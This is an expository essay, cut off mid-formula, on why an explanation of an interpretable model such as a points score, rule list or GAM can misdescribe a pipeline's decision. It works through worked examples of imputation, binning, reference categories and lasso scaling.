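# Why the explanation of an interpretable model can misdescribe the decisions of the pipeline around it

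## The model and the pipeline around it

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose structure a person can read and follow without a second model to explain it. Doctors, lenders and courts have long used such models (criminologists had a points score for parole violation in 1928), and machine-learning methods can now fit the same kinds of model to data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines them as models whose form the designer has restricted, in ways that depend on the domain, so that people can understand them more easily. For data in tables, the restriction usually includes a limit on size. For high-stakes decisions, the survey recommends using interpretable models wherever possible, rather than complex models with explanations attached.

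A model seldom decides anything alone. Before it runs, software or a clerk cleans, converts and completes the record of the case. After it runs, a rule or a person turns its output into an action. The pipeline is this whole route from the raw record to the final decision, together with the choices people made in building it. An explanation can therefore describe the model perfectly and still give the wrong reason for the decision.

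### Three models that a person can read

A points score adds and subtracts a few small whole numbers. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens patients for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient whose total is above 1 screens positive.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
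| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A reader can work out everything the score can do from the table in a few minutes. Any one of the first three items is enough for a man to screen positive. A woman loses 6 points, so she needs 8 from the other items. She therefore screens positive exactly when she meets at least two of three conditions, which are age 60 or over, hypertension, and a body mass index of 40 or over.

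Some points scores give an estimate of risk rather than a yes or no. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS2, a stroke score whose items and points came from a panel of experts. A patient with diabetes (1 point) and an earlier stroke (2 points) scores 3, which a conversion table matches to a stroke risk of 5.9%. The table runs from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. The score does not specify the risk at which a doctor should act.

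A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* builds one for 150 irises of three species. A flower is labelled *Iris setosa* if its petal is at most 2.45 cm long. If the petal is longer, the flower is labelled *versicolor* when the petal is at most 1.75 cm wide and *virginica* when it is wider. These two questions misclassify 4% of the flowers. The reader can see exactly how any flower got its label, and that the length and width of the sepals, which were also measured, make no difference. But people can still misread a tree. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite an experiment in which people tended to pick the attribute in the first question as the most important one, which it need not be.

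The third example, the generalized additive model (GAM), suits continuous measurements such as age or blood glucose. It gives each feature a curve of its own and adds up the heights of the curves:

$$\ell(E[y]) = \beta_0 + s_1(z_1) + s_2(z_2) + \dots + s_k(z_k)$$

A feature $z_j$ is an input in the form the model receives. The function $s_j$ is its curve, $\beta_0$ is a constant, $E[y]$ is the expected outcome (for a yes-or-no outcome, the probability of yes), and $\ell$ is a link function that puts the outcome on a scale where addition makes sense. For probabilities this is usually the log-odds scale. In an invented example, a diabetes model has a constant of −2, and for one patient the glucose curve gives +1.5 and the weight curve gives +0.3. The sum is −0.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 45%. Since no curve depends on the other features, each can be plotted and read alone.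 Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, call these plots "an exact description of how GAMs compute a prediction". Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features, which are harder to read and need a heatmap. A points score is the special case in which every curve is a staircase with whole-number steps.

### Post-hoc explanation and SHAP

Many models are too complicated to read this way, and others are trade secrets. For those, practitioners use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the model after training. Most commonly, as Rudin (2018) describes it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the account is a second model that should replicate most of what the first one does. Rudin objects that a second model that matched the first everywhere could replace it, so an explanation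 of this kind has to be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. The second model can also reach the same outputs in a different way. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, and found that race mattered in the linear model. It concluded that race mattered in COMPAS too, which did not follow, because COMPAS could have produced those outputs without using race. Sokol and Vogt distinguish such explanations from post-hoc methods that only change an input and record what the model does, whose results are true of the model but incomplete.

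SHAP is the post-hoc method that matters most for the evidence on pipelines. It divides one prediction among the features with a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give it as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

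where $N$ is the set of features and $v(S)$ is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in $S$. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the combination $S$, and the fraction is a weight for averaging over combinations. With two features the average is easy to do by hand. Suppose that a model's average predicted risk of default is 10%, that knowing only an applicant's debt moves it to 30%, that knowing only the missed payments moves it to 20%, and that both together give 60%. Debt adds 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 30. Missed payments add 10 or 30, so theirs is 20. The two values sum to 50, which is the distance from the average to this applicant's prediction, and they always do sum in this way. The sign shows the direction of a feature's contribution and the absolute value its importance.

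Rudin and colleagues say that SHAP is unnecessary for interpretable models, because one can already see which variables they use and how. That is reasonable, but a direct reading of the model and a SHAP value both start from the features as the model receives them, after somebody has prepared the data.

### Decision-time steps and build-time choices

The decision on a single case is a chain of functions:

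$$g(x) = d\bigl(f(p(x)),\, c\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the raw record, $p$ prepares it, $f$ is the model, $d$ is the rule that turns the model's output into an action, and $c$ is anything else that affects the decision, such as limited capacity or an officer's judgement. In the sleep apnea example, $p$ calculates body mass index from height and weight and converts it into two yes-or-no features, $f$ adds the points, and $d$ recommends a diagnostic test to anyone who scores above 1. If the clinic has only twenty free appointments that month, that limit is part of $c$.

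The term $c$ can be a large part of a decision. Rudin points out that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to combine it with the score. She suspects that many judges do not know this. The decision rule can also change. Ustun and Rudin list as advantages of risk scores that users can choose a cut-off after the model is deployed and can override its predictions. Either way, $g$ changes while $f$ stays the same.

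The formula takes the record as its input, so it doesn't account for data-entry mistakes, which are not rare. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, over half of all surveys will contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent).

Preparation, model and decision rule are the decision-time steps, which run again on every new case. The people who built them also made build-time choices: which records to learn from, what target to predict, which features to construct, what type of model to fit and how to tune it. The American Mathematical Society's article has a good example, a three-question tree that identifies heart-attack patients at risk of dying within 30 days. The researchers had 19 variables on 215 patients at one medical center. They also decided that labeling an at-risk patient a survivor was worse than the opposite mistake,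 in the ratio 8 to 3. This ratio isn't part of the tree's questions, but it helps determine the labels the tree gives. At the end of a path where a fraction $q$ of the patients died, the label "at risk" gives a smaller weighted error when $3(1-q) < 8q$, that is, when $q$ is above 3/11, or about 27%. With equal weights the threshold would be 50%. So with the same patients and questions, a group in which 30% died is labeled "at risk" under the 8-to-3 ratio but "survivor" under equal weights.

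Anyone who can run the pipeline can study a decision-time step by altering the input records and observing how the output changes. A build-time choice is the same for every record, so seeing its effect generally requires rebuilding the pipeline with a different choice and comparing the results.

Advocates of interpretable models know this well. Rudin came to the subject through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable accounting data that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. She interprets models partly to find problems in the data.

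*Does the Model Say What the Data Says?* (2025) observes that most approaches to interpretability, including readable models, explain behaviour while taking the dataset as given. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier surveys of the field and found that most concentrate on explaining predictions, while only a few deal with the data. Records of how a model was built can also lack a place for $p$. In the experiments of *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), the logging tool had no category for preprocessing steps, and they were wrongly recorded among the model's parameters.

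### Two kinds of faithfulness

Rudin's case for interpretable models is that they supply their own explanations, "faithful to what the model actually computes". An explanation is faithful to the model if it correctly states how the model turns its inputs into its output. In the notation above, it is true of $f$ at the point $p(x)$. An explanation is faithful to the pipeline if it correctly states what in the raw record and the surrounding steps determined the decision, which makes it true of $g$ at $x$. An interpretable model gives the first kind of faithfulness more or less for free. It gives the second only if nothing that matters happened in $p$, $d$ or $c$. (Whether an explanation that meets only the first standard deserves to be called unfaithful is a matter of dispute.)

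A loan example with invented numbers shows how a model's explanation can misdescribe the pipeline's decision. A lender gives applicants 2 points if their debt exceeds 35% of their income and 1 point for each missed payment, and refuses the loan at 3 points. One applicant has an income of 30,000, a debt of 12,000 and an empty missed-payments field. The lender's software fills empty fields with the median from the training data, which is 1 for missed payments.

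| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, $p$ | Divide debt by income | 40% |
| Preparation, $p$ | Fill the empty field with the training median | 1 missed payment |
| Model, $f$ | 2 points for debt above 35%, 1 point per missed payment | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Decision rule, $d$ | Refuse at 3 points | Loan refused |

According to the score, the applicant was refused because they got 2 points for high debt and 1 for a missed payment. This explanation describes the model completely and correctly, but nobody recorded a missed payment. With a 0 in that field, the total would be 2 and the lender would grant the loan, so the refusal depended on a number that came from other people's files. The lender doesn't know whether the applicant ever missed a payment.

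The part of the explanation about debt also holds for the pipeline. The applicant does have the debt, and paying off 1,500 of it would bring the ratio down to 35% and the score to 1, which is enough for the loan even with the filled-in missed payment. But the part about a missed payment misleads the applicant, who will look for one, dispute it, or resolve to pay on time in future. An explanation faithful to the pipeline would include the facts that the field was empty, that the software filled in a 1, and that this 1 decided the outcome. The obvious response would then be to send in a payment history.

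Another applicant could have the same income and debt, and one missed payment that a bank actually recorded. After preparation, both applicants have the same features, so their scores and explanations are also the same, whether one reads the model directly or computes SHAP values from the model and its features. Because $p$ removed the difference between the two applicants, no method that looks only at $f$ and its inputs can recover it.

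The pipeline in the example fills the gap at decision time, but the value 1 comes from two choices the lender made at build time, which records to train on and the use of the median as the filler. (Separately, filling gaps in the training data can change the fitted model.) If the lender had trained on customers with a median of 0 missed payments and arrived at the same points, the same form would have scored 2, and the applicant would have received the loan.

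## How a true account of a model can misdescribe a decision

The lender in the loan example described its score correctly but still gave the applicant a wrong reason for the refusal. Whether this counts against interpretable models depends on what their advocates claim about them, and the central claim is narrower than it sounds.

### What Rudin's argument guarantees

Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with a second model holds even when the second model's predictions rarely differ from the black box's. If they match 90% of the time, nobody knows which 10% of the explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust any of them. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

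One of her examples is a rule list for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
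4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS on those data. For a man of 22 with two priors, the second rule produces the prediction and is the whole explanation, since the list has no hidden calculation that could also have used his address.

But suppose the man's file shows one conviction and one charge that the prosecutor dropped. If the people who built the list counted only convictions, he has one prior and the prediction is no arrest. If they counted charges, he has two and the prediction is arrest. The list could be the same in both cases, because it doesn't specify how to count priors. A reader can see all of $f$, and the guarantee covers $f$ at the point $p(x)$, but the counting happens in $p$, and whatever a judge does with the prediction happens in $d$.

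Rudin doesn't claim more than this. She notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Her argument that simple models can match complex ones is about structured data with meaningful features, after preprocessing. She also warns that anyone who trusts an automated system in medicine must also trust its database, including how complete it is and how people processed it. Her warning is about black boxes, but it applies equally to a rule list.

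Later restatements of the claim differ in scope. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) makes the narrow claim that the recommendations of such models "faithfully reflect how predictions are generated". Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, make a claim about decisions when they write that logical models provide rules that "faithfully describe, for instance, why someone's loan was denied". This holds in the setting they analyze, because a positive output from the model is a denial and the only preparation they describe is to convert the applicant's features into yes-or-no conditions. It can fail once the lender's software fills in missing values or a loan officer can overrule the model.

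Rudin's argument can be turned against the interpretable model if the pipeline takes the place of the black box and the model takes the place of its explanation. Suppose that 10% of loan files contain a blank that the software fills, and that the account of the score gives the right reason for the other 90%. An applicant who sees only that account is in much the same position as someone reading an explanation of a black box that is right 90% of the time. The parallel is imperfect because the model is a working part of the pipeline rather than an imitation of it, and because someone with access to the raw files can find the blanks, whereas the errors in an account of a black box could be anywhere.

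### "Why are these the rules?"

A second limit has to do with how the rules came about. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article, separate two complaints about machine learning that people tend to run together. One is that a model is inscrutable, meaning that nobody can follow it. The other is that it is nonintuitive, meaning that people can follow it but can't make sense of the relationships it relies on. (They were not replying to Rudin's essay, though they do comment on her earlier work.)

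A model is no longer inscrutable when people can simulate it, meaning they can work out its output from its inputs. Selbst and Barocas accept this as a minimum requirement, but point out that it doesn't explain "why the model behaves the way it does". People need to follow a model's rules to evaluate them, but they also need to know "Why are these the rules?" Selbst and Barocas don't think it is enough to answer that the rules reflect patterns in the training data. The answer must also cover the developers' goals, their constraints, and the choices they made while building the model, including the labels and the treatment of outliers. They want developers to document these choices and how the organization uses the output.

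Their credit example shows how far back the answer can lie. A lender may want to minimize defaults or to maximize profit, and these aims call for different targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant has a 5% chance of default and would pay 500 in interest, that another has a 20% chance and would pay 4,000, and that the lender loses 6,000 on any default. The expected profits are

$$0.95 \times 500 - 0.05 \times 6{,}000 = 175$$

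$$0.80 \times 4{,}000 - 0.20 \times 6{,}000 = 2{,}000$$

A model that predicts default well ranks the first applicant higher, while a model that predicts profit well ranks the second higher. Both could be five-line points scores with true explanations. If the lender uses the default score and refuses the second applicant, the explanation will list the entries in the file that raised the risk of default, but it won't include the fact that the lender could have ranked people by something else.

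In a study of recidivism models, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin used only features with an intuitive relationship to the outcome. Selbst and Barocas note in a footnote that starting from other features might have produced a model "simple enough to inspect but too strange to square with intuition". So when a short model seems self-explanatory, that is partly because people chose its inputs before fitting it.

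This conceptual argument establishes that a set of rules doesn't show how it came about. The article doesn't measure how often a different history would have changed somebody's decision.

### Readable models with unreadable inputs

Sokol and Vogt worry instead that people may not understand the explanation at all. They hold that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension, and give the example of a sparse linear model trained on complex embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that another model computes to represent something like a text or an image, and the individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could name. A score on such inputs might be 0.8 times coordinate 212 minus 0.5 times coordinate 40. A reader can check the arithmetic and state exactly how much each coordinate contributed without learning anything about the case.

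This explanation is faithful to the model in exactly the sense that Rudin describes. She could reply that she wouldn't call the model interpretable, since her examples rely on naturally meaningful features. That seems right, but it concedes the main point, because interpretability then depends partly on what happened before the data reached the model. (It also depends on size. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) makes the familiar point that rule lists, trees and additive models get harder to follow as they grow.)

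When someone wants to find out what drove a decision, unreadable inputs may be less dangerous than readable ones. An applicant won't form a false belief from "coordinate 212" because it means nothing to them, but they will take "one missed payment" as a fact about the file, even if it is wrong.

Sokol and Flach (2021) argue in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that any element of the workflow can be opaque, so a comprehensive explanation may need to cover the entire predictive pipeline, including how people collected and processed the data, what the model assumes and what its predictions mean. Predictions depend on models and models depend on data, so if nobody can understand the attributes in the data, explanations in terms of those attributes will be opaque too. Sokol and Flach add that data "are already a model", because a dataset is a partial view of something and comes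 with assumptions and measurement errors. Even the number of prior offenses in the CORELS list depends on somebody's decision about what counts as a prior offense.

They say only that explanations *may* need to cover all this. They also acknowledge that several partial explanations of the same system can overwhelm the reader, and can even contradict each other when the reader has no shared context for them.

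### The objection that the account is only incomplete

A defender of interpretable models can accept everything so far and still deny that anyone has misdescribed anything, because the explanation is only of the model. It leaves out the preparation of the data and the history of the rules, but every explanation leaves something out, and it seems unfair to call this one unfaithful because it is not a different, much longer explanation.

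The literature gives this objection some support. Sokol and Vogt, as mentioned earlier, accept that an incomplete account can be true of the model, and Zhong and colleagues build incompleteness into their definition. Suppose that a case satisfies a rule with the set of conditions $f_r$, and that the rule leads to a denial. An explanation $e$, also a set of conditions that the case satisfies, is faithful if

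$$f_r \subseteq e$$

so it must contain every condition of one rule that applied. If "income below 5K" and "not employed" are each enough for a denial, and an applicant meets both, the lender may name just one, as long as it adds that there may be other reasons.

An account can therefore be true but incomplete. Reading the model won't show whether the accounts people give of pipelines are of this kind or are false. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) complain in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that the field has no consistent definition or test of inherent explainability, even for models. They distinguish an explainable model, which allows for an explanation, from an explained one, which has a verified explanation. A stated reason for a decision needs verifying in the same way. It can be false, it can be true but leave out the factor that decided the case, or it can be true of the model while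 readers take it as a claim about the world.

### Changing the record

It is true that the score added 1 point for missed payments, but the lender would be wrong to tell the loan applicant, "We refused you partly because you missed a payment," since the file contains no missed payment. The two claims are easy to confuse because the feature and the event have the same name. The objection about incompleteness doesn't cover this error, because the lender would have to retract the false claim rather than add missing information.

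One can detect a false reason of this kind by changing the raw record and checking whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. A recent definition of faithfulness is close to this already. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution (a set of relevance scores for the inputs) faithful, relative to a model and a family of interventions, if it meets two conditions. The scores must predict the observed effects of the interventions to within a tolerance $\xi$, and the interventions must belong to a family that the model's training supports. The definition is for language models, but the first condition carries over to a pipeline if the changes are made to the record $x$ and the effect is measured on the decision $g$:

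$$\bigl|\hat{\Delta}(x, x') - \bigl(g(x') - g(x)\bigr)\bigr| \le \xi$$

Here $x'$ is the altered record, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change in the decision that the explanation implies. Let $g$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan, and suppose we replace the blank in the missed-payments field with a 0. Neither version of the file contains a missed payment, so if missed payments determined the decision, it should stay the same and $\hat{\Delta} = 0$. But as the earlier example showed, the refusal becomes a loan, so $g(x') - g(x) = -1$ and the stated reason fails.

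To test what drove a decision, an analyst should change the record rather than the features computed from it. In the sleep apnea score from the previous section, a man under 60 without hypertension whose body mass index is 41 gets 2 points for being at 30 or over and 2 more for being at 40 or over, so he screens positive with 4. If an analyst switches off either item alone, 2 points remain, which is still above the cut-off of 1. The analyst would conclude that neither item made a difference, although body mass index is the only reason the man screened positive. Switching off only the first item also describes an impossible person, since nobody is above 40 without being above 30, and the requirement that training should support the intervention is meant to exclude such cases. If the analyst instead lowers the weight in the record until the index is 29, both items switch off, the total is 0,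 and the man screens negative.

The tester also has to be clear about what the explanation implies, which is harder than it looks. Zhong and colleagues want lenders to be able to give reasons without letting competitors copy the model, so they allow an explanation to include conditions that the rule lacks. If the rule is "income below 5K", a lender may tell a 20-year-old applicant that the reason was "income below 5K and age 20 or under". They argue, correctly, that the lender could have split the rule into one rule for each age group without changing any prediction, and then quoted the one that applied. The explanation therefore meets their definition, but an applicant who reapplies at 21 with an income still below 5K will be refused again.

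This explanation is true if it means that the two properties are sufficient for refusal (everyone with both is refused), but it is false about age if it is meant to list what made a difference. Most people who are refused want to know what made a difference, so a lender that means only that the properties are sufficient should say so.

### Changing how the pipeline was built

The man of 22 with one conviction and one dropped charge is a harder case. Suppose the developers counted charges as priors. The explanation for his predicted arrest is then that he is between 21 and 23 and has two or three priors. If the dropped charge were deleted from his file, the prediction would change to no arrest, as the explanation implies. So the stated reason passes the test on the record, and nothing in it is false under the developers' definition of a prior. But it omits that they could reasonably have counted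 convictions instead, which would have given him one prior.

To find an omission like this, someone has to change a defensible choice made in building the pipeline, rebuild it and check whether the stated reason still holds. Rebuilding matters because counting priors differently in the training data could change the rules as well as this man's total. If the rules come out the same, the stated reason no longer applies to him. Another man of 22, with three convictions and no dropped charges, gets the same prediction with the same explanation, but his reason holds under either count. The explanation therefore doesn't show whether a man's prediction depends on a contestable definition.

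The objection about incompleteness is much stronger here. A driver fined for doing 55 in a 50 zone has received a good explanation, even though the council could have set the limit at 60. Nobody thinks the ticket misdescribes the offense. One difference is that drivers know somebody chose the limit, while a person who reads "two or three priors" in a rule derived from data may well suppose that the data determined those numbers.

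How much the omission matters also depends on what the explanation is for. Selbst and Barocas distinguish explanations that help people act from explanations that let people judge whether a decision was justified. Someone who wants to qualify for a loan next year needs to know the current rules, not their history. But an explanation that serves only that purpose takes the rules as given, and Selbst and Barocas object that it shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. Someone who wants to contest the decision needs to know about the choice that determined it.

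The test's weakness is that its result depends on which alternatives count as "defensible". The range can be made wide enough that hardly any reason survives, or narrow enough that they all do. A result therefore means something only relative to a stated list of alternatives, such as convictions or charges, and someone has to argue for that list. Failing the test shows that the stated reason holds only because of a choice the explanation doesn't mention, but the reason can still be true. The pipeline as built did predict arrest because of two priors.

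### Readings about the world

The CORELS list predicts arrests, and it would work equally well if priors had no effect on behavior and were only correlated with something else, such as living where the police make more stops. Readers could also mistake the list for a claim that having two or three priors at 22 makes a person likely to offend again.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that checks of reliability and faithfulness do not show that a model works the way the phenomenon does, which a claim about the structure of the world requires. Reliability checks compare the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness checks compare the explanation with the model. The paper is about opaque models, but the argument also applies to interpretable ones. An interpretable model passes the faithfulness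 check automatically, but it may still work differently from the phenomenon.

Neither of the tests above can close this gap, which requires evidence from outside the pipeline. Changing the number of priors in a file will change the prediction just as the rule implies. The rule may also hold in every defensible rebuild, because all the rebuilt versions learn from the same arrest records. Oh and Jin allow that explanations can support candidate hypotheses when there is external corroboration. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* instead combines interpretable models with a causal framework, which is meant to reduce bias and keep the models from exploiting spurious correlations. A claim about the world then depends on the causal assumptions being right, which a reader can't check by reading the model.

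## Features recoded before the model sees them

Before a model runs, software usually recodes the record. It sorts ages into bands, merges small categories, rescales measurements and calculates ratios. The weights in a points score or a linear model apply to these recoded features, but most readers want to know about age, income or kilograms. To translate the weights into those terms, they have to know the recoding and do a short calculation.

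### The effect of a raw input

The chain rule from calculus supplies the calculation. Suppose that preparation turns the record $x$ into features $z_k = p_k(x)$, and that the model adds these up with weights $w_k$. When a raw input $x_j$ changes slightly, the model's output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f(p(x))}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{\partial p_k(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

So for every feature built from the input, one multiplies the model's weight by the slope of the recoding, and then adds up the products. (In a GAM, the slope of the feature's curve takes the place of the weight.)

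In an invented example, a model of default risk has a weight of −2 on the natural logarithm of income. The slope of the logarithm is 1 divided by income, so an extra 1,000 a year lowers the model's output by about 0.1 for someone who earns 20,000 and by about 0.02 for someone who earns 100,000. The weight is correct and is the same for both people, but the raise has five times as much effect for the lower earner.

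### Bins and their edges

Binning replaces a number with the interval it falls in. Its slope is zero inside a bin, and its output jumps at the edge. For this reason, *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) finds derivatives unsuitable for decision trees and other models with flat pieces, and favors measuring the change over a step large enough to cross an edge.

In the sleep apnea score, a man who is 1.75 m tall gets 2 points for body mass index at about 92 kg and 2 more at 122.5 kg. Suppose he weighs 122 kg, is under 60 and has no hypertension. He has 2 points and screens positive. If he lost 30 kg, he would still have 2 points, but if he then lost one more kilogram, he would have none and screen negative. "Body mass index contributed 2 points" is true of him at both 122 kg and 92 kg, but a doctor who wanted to know how much his weight mattered would also need to know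 how far he was above the threshold for those points.

Scorecards always involve this loss. *How Simple Can It Get?* notes that replacing continuous values with yes-or-no conditions preserves the direction of each effect but not the values. The number of bins is also a compromise. According to *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), overly coarse bins merge groups with different outcomes, while overly fine bins contain too few observations for stable estimates.

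A person or an algorithm also has to place the edges. *BoolXLLM* (2026) reports that standard methods often produce arbitrary conditions such as "age > 36.33", and uses a language model to propose more natural ones, such as "age > 35", before the rules are learned. A 36-year-old meets the second condition but not the first. Because the new edge is set before training, the resulting rule at least describes the model accurately. If a developer instead rounded 36.33 to 35 after training, only in the explanation, the explanation would be false for everyone between those ages.

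When an algorithm chooses the bin edges, much of the learning from data can happen in the preparation step. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) examines credit scoring with binning and logistic regression, and grades methods by how freely the data shape them. Ordinary logistic regression ranks near the bottom because the data determine only its weights. Binning with a tree algorithm gets the same grade as decision trees because the data determine its structure. A lender who bins this way but shows only the regression weights therefore leaves out the more flexible part of the system.

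### Merged categories

Merging categories is roughly like binning numbers. If a developer combines two groups, moving a record from one to the other no longer affects the model. Hwang and colleagues used census data with eight racial categories and a null value. They note that practitioners often pool the small categories into "other", which leads to arbitrary groupings.

Merging groups loses little information if they have similar effects, and *Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables* (2011) recommends searching the data for such groups. If their effects differ, the model can recover part of the difference through other features. Suppose two merged groups have different outcomes and mostly live in different districts. A model trained after the merge may give the district a larger weight, and its explanations will then include the district but not the group. These explanations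 are faithful to the model, but someone would have to train it again with the groups separate to find out that the district's weight depended on the merge.

### The choice of a reference category

Linear models can't use a category such as "group B" directly, so software usually gives each category its own yes-or-no column (one-hot encoding). *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018) points out that if the model also has a constant, the data can't determine the coefficients. Adding 1 to the constant and subtracting 1 from every group's coefficient, for example, would leave all predictions the same. The usual solution is to fix the coefficient of one group, the reference category, at zero.

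Suppose that a model has a constant of 2, and that groups A, B and C have effects of 0, 1 and 3 when A is the reference. If a developer makes C the reference instead, the effects become −3, −2 and 0, and the constant rises to 5 to compensate.

| Group | Effect with A as reference | Effect with C as reference | Prediction with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 5 |

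If the output is a risk of default, belonging to B raises the risk by 1 in the first version, which compares B with A, and lowers it by 2 in the second, which compares B with C. A lender that lists every feature with a positive weight as a reason for refusal would therefore cite membership in B under the first version but not the second, even though both versions give every applicant the same score. The differences between groups are the same in both versions, so the explanation is safe if it names the comparison group.

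Fewer than half of recent social science publications reported the reference category, according to a finding by Johfre and Freese (2021) cited in Kowal (2024), *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers*. In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, Johfre and Freese argue that the choice of category affects how people interpret results because it draws attention to some contrasts over others. They also found that three of four recent tables with race or gender in two leading journals used a dominant group, such as men or white people, as the reference.

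A model's weights are harder to interpret when the model allows an effect to differ between groups. Kowal's example predicts the reading scores of fourth-graders in North Carolina. In a simple model, the weight for racial residential isolation is −0.036 and applies to all students. If the effect may vary by race and White is the reference group, the same line of the output shows −0.022, which is the effect for White students only. The effect for Black students is that figure plus a separate term of −0.030, or −0.052. Kowal proposes a coding in which the main line shows the average of the group effects, weighted by group size. That average is −0.030, and the effects for White and Black students are still −0.022 and −0.052.

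So far the coding has changed only the description. It can also change the model if the fitting method penalizes large weights, as the lasso does. The lasso is a form of regression that adds a penalty for the total size of the weights and sets many to exactly zero, which makes it popular for short, readable models. In the example with three groups, the absolute weights sum to 4 when A is the reference, 3 when B is, and 5 when C is. The same predictions therefore incur different penalties, so the lasso will generally produce different predictions when the reference changes. As *Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables* notes, the shrinkage depends on the coding and the reference category, which is usually arbitrary. Ollier and Viallon (2015), in *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso*, show that the performance of a penalized model with group-specific effects also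 depends on the reference category.

### Scaling

Scaling is harmless in an ordinary linear model, as long as readers check the units before comparing the sizes of two weights. A weight of 0.05 per year of age, for example, is the same as 0.5 per decade.

With a penalty, the scale helps to determine which features the model keeps. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive what happens to yes-or-no features in the lasso. Let $q$ be the share of records in which the feature is 1, $v = q(1-q)$ its variance, $s$ the number by which the developer divides it, $\beta$ its true effect (taken here as positive) and $\lambda$ the penalty. If the features are uncorrelated and there is no noise, the estimated effect on the original scale is

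$$\hat\beta = \frac{\max(\beta n v / s - \lambda,\ 0)}{n v / s}$$

where $n$ is the number of records. The table applies this to two features that both have a true effect of 1, with an invented penalty of $0.02n$.

| Scaling | Feature present in 50% of records | Feature present in 1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| None ($s = 1$) | 0.92 | 0 |
| Standard deviation ($s = \sqrt{v}$) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Variance ($s = v$) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

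Without scaling, the rare feature drops out of the model, although it matters just as much as the common one to a person who has it. Scaling by the variance treats the two alike, but Larsson and Wallin warn that it makes the estimates more variable. (Developers normally tune the penalty separately for each scaling, so the comparison within a row means more than the comparison down a column.)

Larsson and Wallin also fitted the lasso to four real datasets after two common kinds of scaling, by standard deviation and by largest absolute value. They converted all the weights back to the original units so that they could be compared. On a housing dataset, one feature had a weight of 0.27 under the first scaling and 0 under the second, while another changed only from 2.8 to 3.1. On a dataset called triazines, the five largest weights under the first scaling were all 0 under the second. A reader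 of either triazines model would see correctly which features it uses, but would have no reason to suspect that the list depended on a routine rescaling. Larsson and Wallin conclude that normalization is "not merely a preprocessing step" and should count as part of the model.

### Ratios and other formulas

The debt-to-income ratio in the loan example has two raw inputs. For the applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 12,000, paying off 1,000 lowers the ratio by 3.3 percentage points, and earning 1,000 more lowers it by 1.3. For someone without debt, income has no effect on the ratio. An explanation that mentions only "high debt" omits that a pay cut can also cause a refusal.

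When an input enters a model twice, its total effect can have the opposite sign to the weight next to its name. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which doctors use to estimate the chance that a patient's kidneys will fail, is an example. It has four inputs: age, sex, the ratio of albumin to creatinine in the urine, and eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. The Austrian *Consensus paper for the standardized laboratory diagnostics of chronic kidney disease* gives the five-year version used outside North America as

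$$\text{risk} = 1 - 0.9365^{\exp(u)}$$

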